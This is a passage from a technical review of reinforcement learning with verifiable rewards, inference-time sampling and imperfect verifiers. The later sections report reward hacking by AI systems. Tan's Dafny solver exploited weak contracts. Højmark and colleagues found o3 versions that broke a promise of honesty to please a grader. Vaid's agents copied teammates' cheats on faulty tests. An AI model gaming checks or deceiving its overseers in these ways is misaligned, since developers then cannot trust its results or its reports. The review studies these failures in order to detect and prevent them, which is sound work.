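The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 with almost no loss of coverage. On the held-out problems, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. A developer who plans to sample many answers should therefore track pass@k during training and may want to stop early.

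The table also shows that training does not always reduce coverage. Across the six training algorithms compared, pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 per cent, against 69.1 per cent for the base model. On MATH500, all six trained solvers scored slightly higher than the base model. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved coverage somewhat, but it remained below the base model's.

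Less varied token choices explain only part of the trained solver's lower coverage. When the team raised the solver's temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's, coverage rose only slightly.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's ability limits what current RLVR can achieve. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained solver's answers, but they measured this on only two AIME problems. The coverage results are stronger evidence, although they come from solvers with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled on DeepSeek-R1's answers had higher coverage than its base model at every k, presumably because R1 supplied solutions that the base model would hardly ever sample.

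### The case that training adds ability

The main reply is that most training runs are too short or use the wrong problems. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. It reports that the trained solver outperformed the starting model across many values of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt.

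*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task to argue that reinforcement learning can build a new skill out of old ones. The team first taught a Llama model made-up functions for transforming text, one at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two functions, and it learned to combine more than two. Because the functions were invented, the model can't have been recalling combinations from its pretraining text. This is good evidence for the paper's claim, but it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning builds new skills when a model trains on ordinary mathematics.

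Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address GRPO's inability to learn from groups in which every answer fails. They ran three rounds of the following procedure:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
2. Choose 20 to 43 problems that the solver can barely solve or just fails to solve, and have a stronger model write solutions to them.
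3. Fine-tune the solver on these solutions.
4. Run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, chosen so that enough groups contain a success.

Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed 538 evaluation problems in 256 attempts, and the trained solvers solved 226 of these. The trained solvers failed 350 problems in total, so they must have failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

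The method clearly lets models solve some problems they did not solve before, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend coverage, and Cai and colleagues report no comparison that isolates the effect of these solutions. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved no AIME 2024 problem at the first attempt and only 16.7 per cent in 256 attempts, far below its published results. If a test condition, such as a short limit on answer length, lowered the starting scores, part of the gain may come from the models learning to cope with that condition.

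The −0.5 average for ordinary RLVR also combines large gains and losses. Pass@256 rose by 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 and fell by 18.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points, but the Llama result covers 500 problems and is unlikely to be chance. Whether RLVR widens or narrows coverage therefore seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

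The largest gains come from a task that general models do badly. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B to turn programming problems into formal Lean specifications, which state exactly what a correct program must do. A specification has to compile, classify test cases correctly and satisfy several model judges. Pass@4 rose from 0.7 to 82.7 per cent for the smaller model and from 14.3 to 84.3 per cent for the larger.

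Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 19,492 examples, many of them written by other models, before applying reinforcement learning, so the gains over the original Qwen models reflect both kinds of training. Reinforcement learning improved pass@4 beyond fine-tuning alone for both model sizes, but with only four attempts, that could just reflect greater reliability on problems the models could already solve.

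Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different starting points and training:

| Study | Starting solver | Training besides reinforcement learning | Result at large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | Pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 | None | Base model ahead |
| Yue and colleagues, programs | Instruction-tuned or distilled | None | Starting model ahead |
| ProRL | 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | None | Trained solver ahead |
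| Cai and colleagues | Five models, three of them instruction-tuned or distilled | 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round | Trained solver ahead |

Ordinary RLVR on mathematics that the base model can already partly solve seems mostly to make the model more reliable. Coverage is more likely to increase with longer training on varied tasks, or when another model supplies solutions that the model being trained wouldn't find alone.

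### Power sampling

If training mostly concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, a different way of sampling might do the same without training. Power sampling tests this idea. It uses no verifier and draws whole answers in proportion to a power of their base probability:

$$p_\alpha(x)\propto p(x)^\alpha,\qquad \alpha>1$$

Suppose one solution has a probability of 0.4 and three others have 0.2 each. With $\alpha=4$, the weights are $0.4^4=0.0256$ and $0.2^4=0.0016$, so the first solution's share rises from 40 to 84 per cent.

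A low temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens the distribution one token at a time, without accounting for the probabilities of later tokens. If the three less likely solutions share a first token, that token has a total probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 1/4, the solver would usually choose that token, so it would reach the likeliest solution in only 16 per cent of samples.

Nobody can list every possible answer to compute the shares directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate the distribution by repeatedly rewriting a draft:

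1. The solver extends the draft by a block of 192 tokens.
2. A script picks a random position in the draft, and the solver rewrites everything after it.
3. The script keeps either the new version $x'$ or the old version $x$, at random, with odds that favour the likelier one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run ten times before the solver adds the next block.

The chance of keeping the new version is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

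where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ as a rewrite of $x$. If the rewrites are ordinary samples from the base model at a temperature of 1, the fraction simplifies to $(p(x')/p(x))^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha=4$, the script then keeps a version half as likely as the old one with a probability of 1/8. Occasionally accepting a less likely version lets the process leave a poor draft that small changes can't improve.

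The solver generates about $NT/(4B)$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where $N$ is the number of rewrites per block, $B$ is the number of tokens per block and $T$ is the number of tokens in the final answer. With $N=10$ and $B=192$, the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens takes $10\times679/(4\times192)=8.84$ times as many. This multiple is proportional to answer length, so an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as an ordinary sample of that length.

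Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same solvers trained by GRPO on MATH problems:

| Solver and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
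| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within about four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, though GRPO had not trained them on programming. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, its coverage was also higher than GRPO's and matched the base model's at large k. Its 60-point lead over GRPO with Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

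Low temperature alone accounts for much of power sampling's gain. On MATH500, it supplied 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13.0 of the 20.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B. It uses no extra tokens beyond any change in answer length. Power sampling should therefore be judged on whether the remaining six to eight points justify about nine times the tokens.

### Simpler selection and failed votes

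Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers work by finding likely answers, not by reproducing the power distribution. They compared scores using Power-SMC, a faster method that extends many partial answers in parallel and periodically replaces low-weight ones with copies of the others. In one run with 64 partial answers, the final set had only six distinct beginnings. They didn't measure the accuracy of Karan and Du's original sampler, but found that at high values of $\alpha$ it mostly accepted more likely text and stopped exploring.

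They then tried best-of-N, ranking answers by the base model's own probability instead of a verifier's score. Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.1 per cent of MATH500 problems at a low temperature and 70.6 per cent with Power-SMC. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token gave 67.2 per cent, a little over half of that gain. Using the total log-probability instead gave only 62.6 per cent, probably because a total favours short answers. A version that kept the four most likely of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens reached 70.0 per cent, most of the gain, without using power sampling.

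However, that version isn't a safe default, because it did worse than low temperature alone for all three solvers tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ordinary best-of-N and Power-SMC performed about equally well there, both within about 1.5 points of low temperature.

Power sampling can also make a majority vote choose the wrong answer. In the earlier example, suppose the three solutions with a probability of 0.2 all reach the right answer and the one with 0.4 reaches a wrong answer. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, so a large enough vote will almost always choose it. Power sampling with $\alpha=4$ gives the wrong answer 84 per cent of the time, so a large vote will almost always choose the wrong answer instead.

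Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found losses of this kind in practice. They took eight ordinary samples per problem and weighted each by $p(x)^{\alpha-1}$, how much power sampling would favour it. With $\alpha=4$, scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The worst drop was from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent, for Nemotron-4B on a set of olympiad problems. Two of the three models improved on a programming benchmark.

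Under these weights, an answer whose log-probability is higher by 2 counts $e^6$, or about 400, times as much. The weighted vote therefore often amounts to picking the most likely of the eight answers, so the results may be weaker evidence about votes among fresh power samples. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by weighting answers by their rank within the group of eight and limiting the advantage of the top ranks. This improved on an ordinary vote in five of the nine cases, and its largest loss was one point.

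### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained solver

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations of RLVR on the same solver in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior fine-tuning, and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then changed how the untrained model generates its answers and measured how much of the 9.3-point gain each change recovered.

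Power sampling recovered almost none of it consistently. On AIME 2025, power sampling raised accuracy from 9.6 to 13.8 per cent, but greedy decoding reached 13.3 per cent. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.6 per cent, below both ordinary sampling and greedy decoding. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored below greedy decoding in both years. Over these long answers, the share that ended in repetition also rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent.

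On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from training across three pairs of models. Karan and Du's results look much better partly because their baseline was ordinary sampling at its weakest, whereas Zhang and colleagues' baseline already used a temperature of 0.6. The trained solvers also differed in how much they wrote. Karan and Du's GRPO model wrote answers only slightly longer than its base model's, while Zhang and colleagues' trained solver wrote twice as much as its base model on AIME. Power sampling may be able to reproduce the effect of training that mostly sharpens short answers, but not of training that teaches a solver to reason at length.

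A far smaller change, replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the trained model's, recovered nearly all of the gain from training. At each step, the system compares the two models' most likely next tokens for the same unfinished answer. If they match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the system uses the trained model's token. These replacements affected about 4 per cent of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the gain from training (95 per cent interval 77 to 109). On MATH500, the same method recovered between 87 and 107 per cent of the gain for the three pairs of models.

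The hybrid uses few borrowed tokens, but each one affects everything the base model writes after it. Answers from the hybrid averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with this word and then letting it continue on its own raised pass@1 to 13.2 per cent, accounting for 35 per cent of the gain. This figure is uncertain because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6 per cent, and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs. The later tokens clearly matter more, adding another 5.2 points after the same opening (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 7.6). When the base model used its own most likely token at the points of disagreement, the additional gain was only 1.5 points, so most of the later tokens' benefit came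 from the trained model's choices.

Those choices are hard to reduce to a rule. A rule that inserted "Wait" at typical places lowered accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent, even though the trained model writes the word about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. In successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues could predict quite well from the base model's uncertainty where the two models would differ most, so the difficulty lies in knowing which token to write there.

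With more attempts, the trained model's lead disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the hybrid's did not:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance (95 per cent interval −0.3 to 10.7). Drawing 92 per cent of whole answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model gave only 61.5 per cent, so combining the models within an answer worked better than mixing their answers. This complicates the claim that RLVR only makes a solver more reliable, because the trained model's choices can help the base model reach more right answers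 even though the trained model alone covers no more problems. Those choices may still lead only to solutions the base model could have found with more attempts.

Zhang and colleagues graded only final answers in this comparison, so some successes at 256 attempts may be lucky guesses. Lucky guesses would probably help the base model most, because it gave 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model and 8.8 for the hybrid.

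The base model compares much better when the models are matched on tokens instead of attempts. Its answers are half as long, so 128 of them use about as many tokens as 64 from the trained model, and they cover slightly more problems (52.5 against 51.9 per cent). When both numbers are doubled, 256 base answers cover 61.6 per cent and 128 trained answers cover 57.1 per cent. The hybrid needs even more computation because it runs both models for every token. Roughly, 64 of its answers take as much computation as 245 from the base model. For these AIME problems, a developer with an exact check and enough computation for hundreds of attempts would therefore do better to sample the untrained model.

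## What happens when the verifier is wrong

Sampling a model hundreds of times without further training works well when the verifier is exact, but most verifiers accept some wrong answers. A wrong answer accepted during selection reaches one user, while one accepted during training teaches the model to produce more like it. With an imperfect verifier, extra computation can make results worse, as it did for beam search on easy problems. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well with the verifier without doing the task.

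### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a system samples answers to a problem until one passes, then returns it. The samples are independent, so earlier failures don't make the next passing answer any more likely to be right. If each attempt passes with probability $q$ and the system makes at most $K$ attempts, its chance of returning a right answer is

$$\big[1-(1-q)^K\big]\;P(\text{right}\mid\text{passed})$$

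A larger budget brings the first factor closer to 1 but doesn't affect the second, the share of passed answers that are right. The accuracy of resampling therefore can't exceed that share, which was 83 per cent in the earlier example of a solver with a 20 per cent success rate. If a stronger solver is right more often than that on its first attempt, the weaker one can't match it at any budget.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how an imperfect verifier limits the gains from resampling on HumanEval. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model and used the original tests as the verifier. They then checked the passing programs with HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same problems. Weaker models' passing programs failed the larger set more often, and many of these models could not have matched a single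 attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

The models are old and the original tests check unusually little, so the gap may be smaller in other settings. But the argument applies to any pass-or-fail check that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

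A low limit on attempts can be best even if computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simple model in which 58 per cent of problems are easy and the solver gets them right 87 per cent of the time. It gets the other 42 per cent right 13 per cent of the time. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following results, where a right program is worth 1 point and an abstention 0:

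| Attempts allowed | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Average points, wrong program costs 1 | Average points, wrong program costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The first attempt returns about five right programs for every wrong one. From the third attempt onwards, newly accepted programs are more often wrong than right, because most of the problems still unsolved are hard. The best limit is two attempts if the penalty for a wrong program is 1 point, and one attempt if it is 2 points. If the penalty is more than about 5 points, the developer is better off not using the solver.

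The team found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models tested when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one. At lower penalties, the best limit varied widely between model families, and the team could not identify why.

### Tail competition

With graded scores, best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this fact to work out what happens as N grows. The highest of many scores depends on the upper tail of their distribution. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of N is roughly

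$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The mean matters most when N is small, but the spread matters more and more as N grows. This leads to three regimes:

| Normally distributed scores | Success rate as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Right answers have the wider spread, or the same spread and a higher mean | Approaches 100% |
| Wrong answers have the wider spread, or the same spread and a higher mean | Approaches 0% |
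| Right and wrong answers have the same distribution | Stays at pass@1 |

The most deceptive case is a scorer that gives right answers a higher average but wrong answers a wider spread. Best-of-N then improves at first and gets worse later. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

$$N^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

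Suppose right answers have a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Then $N^*$ is about 23. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.1 instead, $N^*$ is about $5\times10^{21}$, which no real system would reach. A wider spread among wrong answers therefore matters in practice only if the difference in standard deviations is large compared with the gap between the means.

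Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and solver. In about 71 per cent of the cases they examined, right answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of wrong answers varied more. Yet with four of their scorers, overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples, because gains on some problems outweighed losses on others.

Their test for when to stop needs no labelled answers:

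1. Draw and score at least 32 answers to the problem.
2. Fit two normal distributions to the scores, and assume that the one with the higher mean represents the right answers.
3. If the other distribution has the wider spread, estimate $N^*$.
4. Stop if $N^*$ is no larger than the number of answers drawn so far. Otherwise, draw more and repeat.

With one small scorer and a budget of 8,192 samples, the test saved 28 per cent of the samples and left overall accuracy at 37.3 per cent. On problems where extra samples reduced accuracy, it fell from 15.8 per cent at 32 samples to 3.7 per cent without the test and 7.9 per cent with it. The test is a good way to save computation, but it prevents only about a third of this drop. It can also stop too early if the scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average and the scores of right answers vary more, but this happened in only 1.4 per cent of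 cases.

### Selection and training at equal distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning against the same imperfect scorers. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter scoring model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy scorers on the gold model's preferences, optimized a solver's answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

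The team measured how far each method had moved from the starting solver by the KL divergence, the same quantity that RLVR penalizes. Best-of-N changes which answers reach the user, so it has a KL divergence too:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=16$ this is about 1.84. The two sides are equal if the sampled answers all differ and no scores tie. If answers repeat, the true distance can be smaller, and it is zero for any $N$ if the solver always gives the same answer.

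With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the scorer's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values, which depend on the scorer. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-N, the gold score is 0.90 at $N=16$, peaks at 1.00 near $N=148$ and falls to 0.66 at $N=60{,}000$. Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. The form of the best-of-N curve was chosen using experimental data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it also fit a new test with $N$ up to 60,000.

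At the same KL divergence, best-of-N had gone through more of the rise and fall in gold score than reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because training can change a solver's answers in many ways that increase the divergence without affecting their scores. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

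There is little evidence that training exploits a scorer more than selection does for the same gain in score, but training can move much further from the original model. Doubling N adds at most 0.69 to the KL divergence of best-of-N, and a divergence of 20 would take about 1.3 billion samples. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

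Using a larger proxy or training it on more data reduced the problem and raised gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger solver gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The decline requires scoring errors that favour unusual bad answers. For example, a scorer may learn from ordinary text that longer answers are better, then give high marks to absurdly long ones. If the errors are instead normally distributed and unrelated to an answer's quality, picking higher-scoring answers still improves quality, though by less than the scores rise. Comparing the tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers leads to the same conclusion, since best-of-N never gets worse when right answers have the higher mean score and both groups have the same spread.

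*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits preference-training methods such as DPO, which have no separate scorer. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not prevent the decline. Yano and colleagues add that very high scores need not be a bad sign, because best-of-N keeps improving if the highest-scoring answers are mostly correct.

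### Proofs of the wrong specification

Even an exact proof checker can supply a flawed reward. In the programming language Dafny, a function can carry a formal contract, and a checker tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract on every permitted input. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 618 Dafny tasks and tested it on 265 others. A program earned 1 point if Dafny proved it correct, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing otherwise. Programs that changed the contract or switched off verification also earned nothing.

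The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but Tan read the outputs for five of these tasks and found two kinds of exploit. In one task, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. In another, the contract included a helper function that calculated the area the program was supposed to find, and the model's program called that function.

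Dafny's proofs were valid in both cases, but the contracts failed to describe the intended task, much as a mistranslated theorem can have a valid Lean proof. The test scores couldn't reveal the problem because the test tasks had the same kinds of weak contract as the training tasks. Tan does not estimate how much of the reward came from exploits. The model may also have learned some real verification, but the rise in reward doesn't establish that it did.

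Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. In a new run on them, the test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filter had removed easy tasks as well as exploitable ones, so the lower scores don't measure how common the exploits had been.

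Another run used the checker's error messages and allowed four attempts per task. By the end of training, its model wrote programs that passed verification for 31.1 per cent of the test tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 9.7 per cent, because the run used a different model, with 30 billion parameters, and the earlier figure includes partial credit for programs that only compiled. The model also learned little about repair, since it succeeded after a failed first attempt in only 3 of 320 logged test runs.

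### What a flawed reward teaches

A solver that learns to exploit a flawed reward may also misbehave more on prompts unlike those used in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a November 2025 Anthropic study as evidence of this. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to break instructions. They caution that this can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

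Their own study asks whether reinforcement learning makes a model try to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary tests can't settle this. When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave identically. The team therefore separated the two:

1. Write thousands of realistic documents stating that the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite.
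2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents, so that it comes to believe them.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and measure the difference in behaviour.

The documents describe only the preferences and never show a model acting on them, so the model can't simply imitate an example.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise:

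| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Later versions also followed the grader's preference more on average in neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Similarly, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, compared with 86 points for a copy trained to exploit tests.

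These o3 versions were never released and the beliefs were artificial, so the results show that this kind of training can increase grader-seeking but don't show how common it is in models that people use. Højmark and colleagues explain why a broader set of training tasks may not remove grader-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards receives full reward, so training gives it no reason to change.

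### Exploits without training

Frozen weights don't prevent reward hacking, because a solver can learn an exploit from its prompt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all running on models with frozen weights. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code specially for the tests, and they could report the fault instead. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

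Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that shared a record of their members' programs, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given this sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but were not given the sentence.

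Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw one, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. The record showed them a method that worked on the faulty test, even when a label marked it as not to be used. Claude Opus 5.5, however, saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

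The habit of cheating mostly lasted only while the earlier conversation remained in context. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted then moved to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

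An exploit's reach therefore depends on where the system stores it:

| Location of the exploit | What it affects | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| One answer chosen by best-of-N | That answer | Change the verifier or reduce N |
| A prompt, shared record or library of lessons | Every run that reads the text | Delete the text |
| The solver's weights | Potentially every later use, even with no verifier present | Return to an earlier version or retrain |

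Verifier mistakes are easier to undo in training-free methods, because deleting text is easier than retraining a model. But if thousands of agents read a shared record, one cheat that the verifier accepts may do as much harm as a bad training run. A temporary exploit can also become part of the solver's weights if a developer uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning on answers that agents copied from the record.

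### Warning signs and remedies

A common warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. Lambert describes this as a recurring pattern in reinforcement learning from human feedback, along with long, confident answers that are no more helpful. In Tan's first run, the training reward reached 0.752 while the test reward fell from 0.581 to 0.539. The model's programs also became very short and repeated the same templates, although the tasks called for different algorithms. Either change is a good reason to read the answers.

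The most useful safeguard is a second verifier that isn't used in selection or training. Stroebl and colleagues could detect the false acceptances only because HumanEval+ contained tests that the first verifier lacked. Tan's test tasks were new to the model but shared the training tasks' flaws, so new problems aren't enough. The second verifier has to make different mistakes from the first, which may require hidden tests, stricter contracts or human readers. It also loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between models, because that is a form of optimization.

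For selection, the second verifier can label the answers that the developer uses to choose N, the number of attempts. The developer should also account for the harm a wrong answer would do, which can reduce the best N to one or two. If nobody can label the answers, the developer can use the tail-competition test, but its main demonstrated benefit is saving samples.

Gao and colleagues found that using a KL penalty to limit drift raised proxy scores at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve gold scores. The penalty acted much like stopping the run early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A developer can therefore use a penalty to slow the run, but still needs the second verifier to decide when to stop.

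Early stopping can preserve a better model. In Tan's run on the filtered tasks, the checkpoint from step 120 scored 0.247 and the one from step 150 scored 0.097. But stopping at the highest score helps only if the score measures the right thing. In the first run, the same rule would have chosen the checkpoint with a reward of 0.581, along with its exploits.

Developers can also retrain the scorer during the run, using fresh judgments of the solver's current answers. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ such stages adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, or about $1.39\beta d$ for four stages. They derived this prediction from their curve under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, and it can't hold as the number of stages grows without limit.

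Auditing outputs can reveal exploits that scores don't show. Tan found the weak contracts by reading outputs for only five tasks, but finding rarer exploits requires reading more. If 5 per cent of accepted answers are exploits, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Once an audit finds exploits, repairing the tasks that allowed them is better than penalizing individual answers, because the solver could exploit the same weakness with a different answer.

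Shared systems should accept programs only after they pass hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. In Vaid's experiments, adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent for an accepted one. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, since agents can't copy what they never see, but nobody has yet tested this in this setting.

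## Working out the cost and choosing a method

Hidden tests and audits add to the cost of any method. Developers pay for training mostly up front, but they pay for training-free methods on every query, so the cheaper choice depends on how many queries the system will answer.

### What each family costs

| Family | Paid once | Paid on every query | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Almost nothing | N answers | Little longer if answers run in parallel |
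| Best-of-N | Verifier, labelled problems to choose N | N answers, N checks | Little longer in parallel, plus the check |
| Step-by-step search | Step scorer suited to the solver | Partial answers, many scores | Longer, because rounds run in sequence |
| Revision | Prompts and a script for the check | An answer, a check and a longer prompt per round | Grows with each round |
| Stored lessons | Practice attempts | Longer prompt | Little longer |
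| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Practice problems, samples, checks, training | One answer | Depends on answer length |
| RLVR | The same, with fresh samples throughout | One answer, often longer | Depends on answer length |

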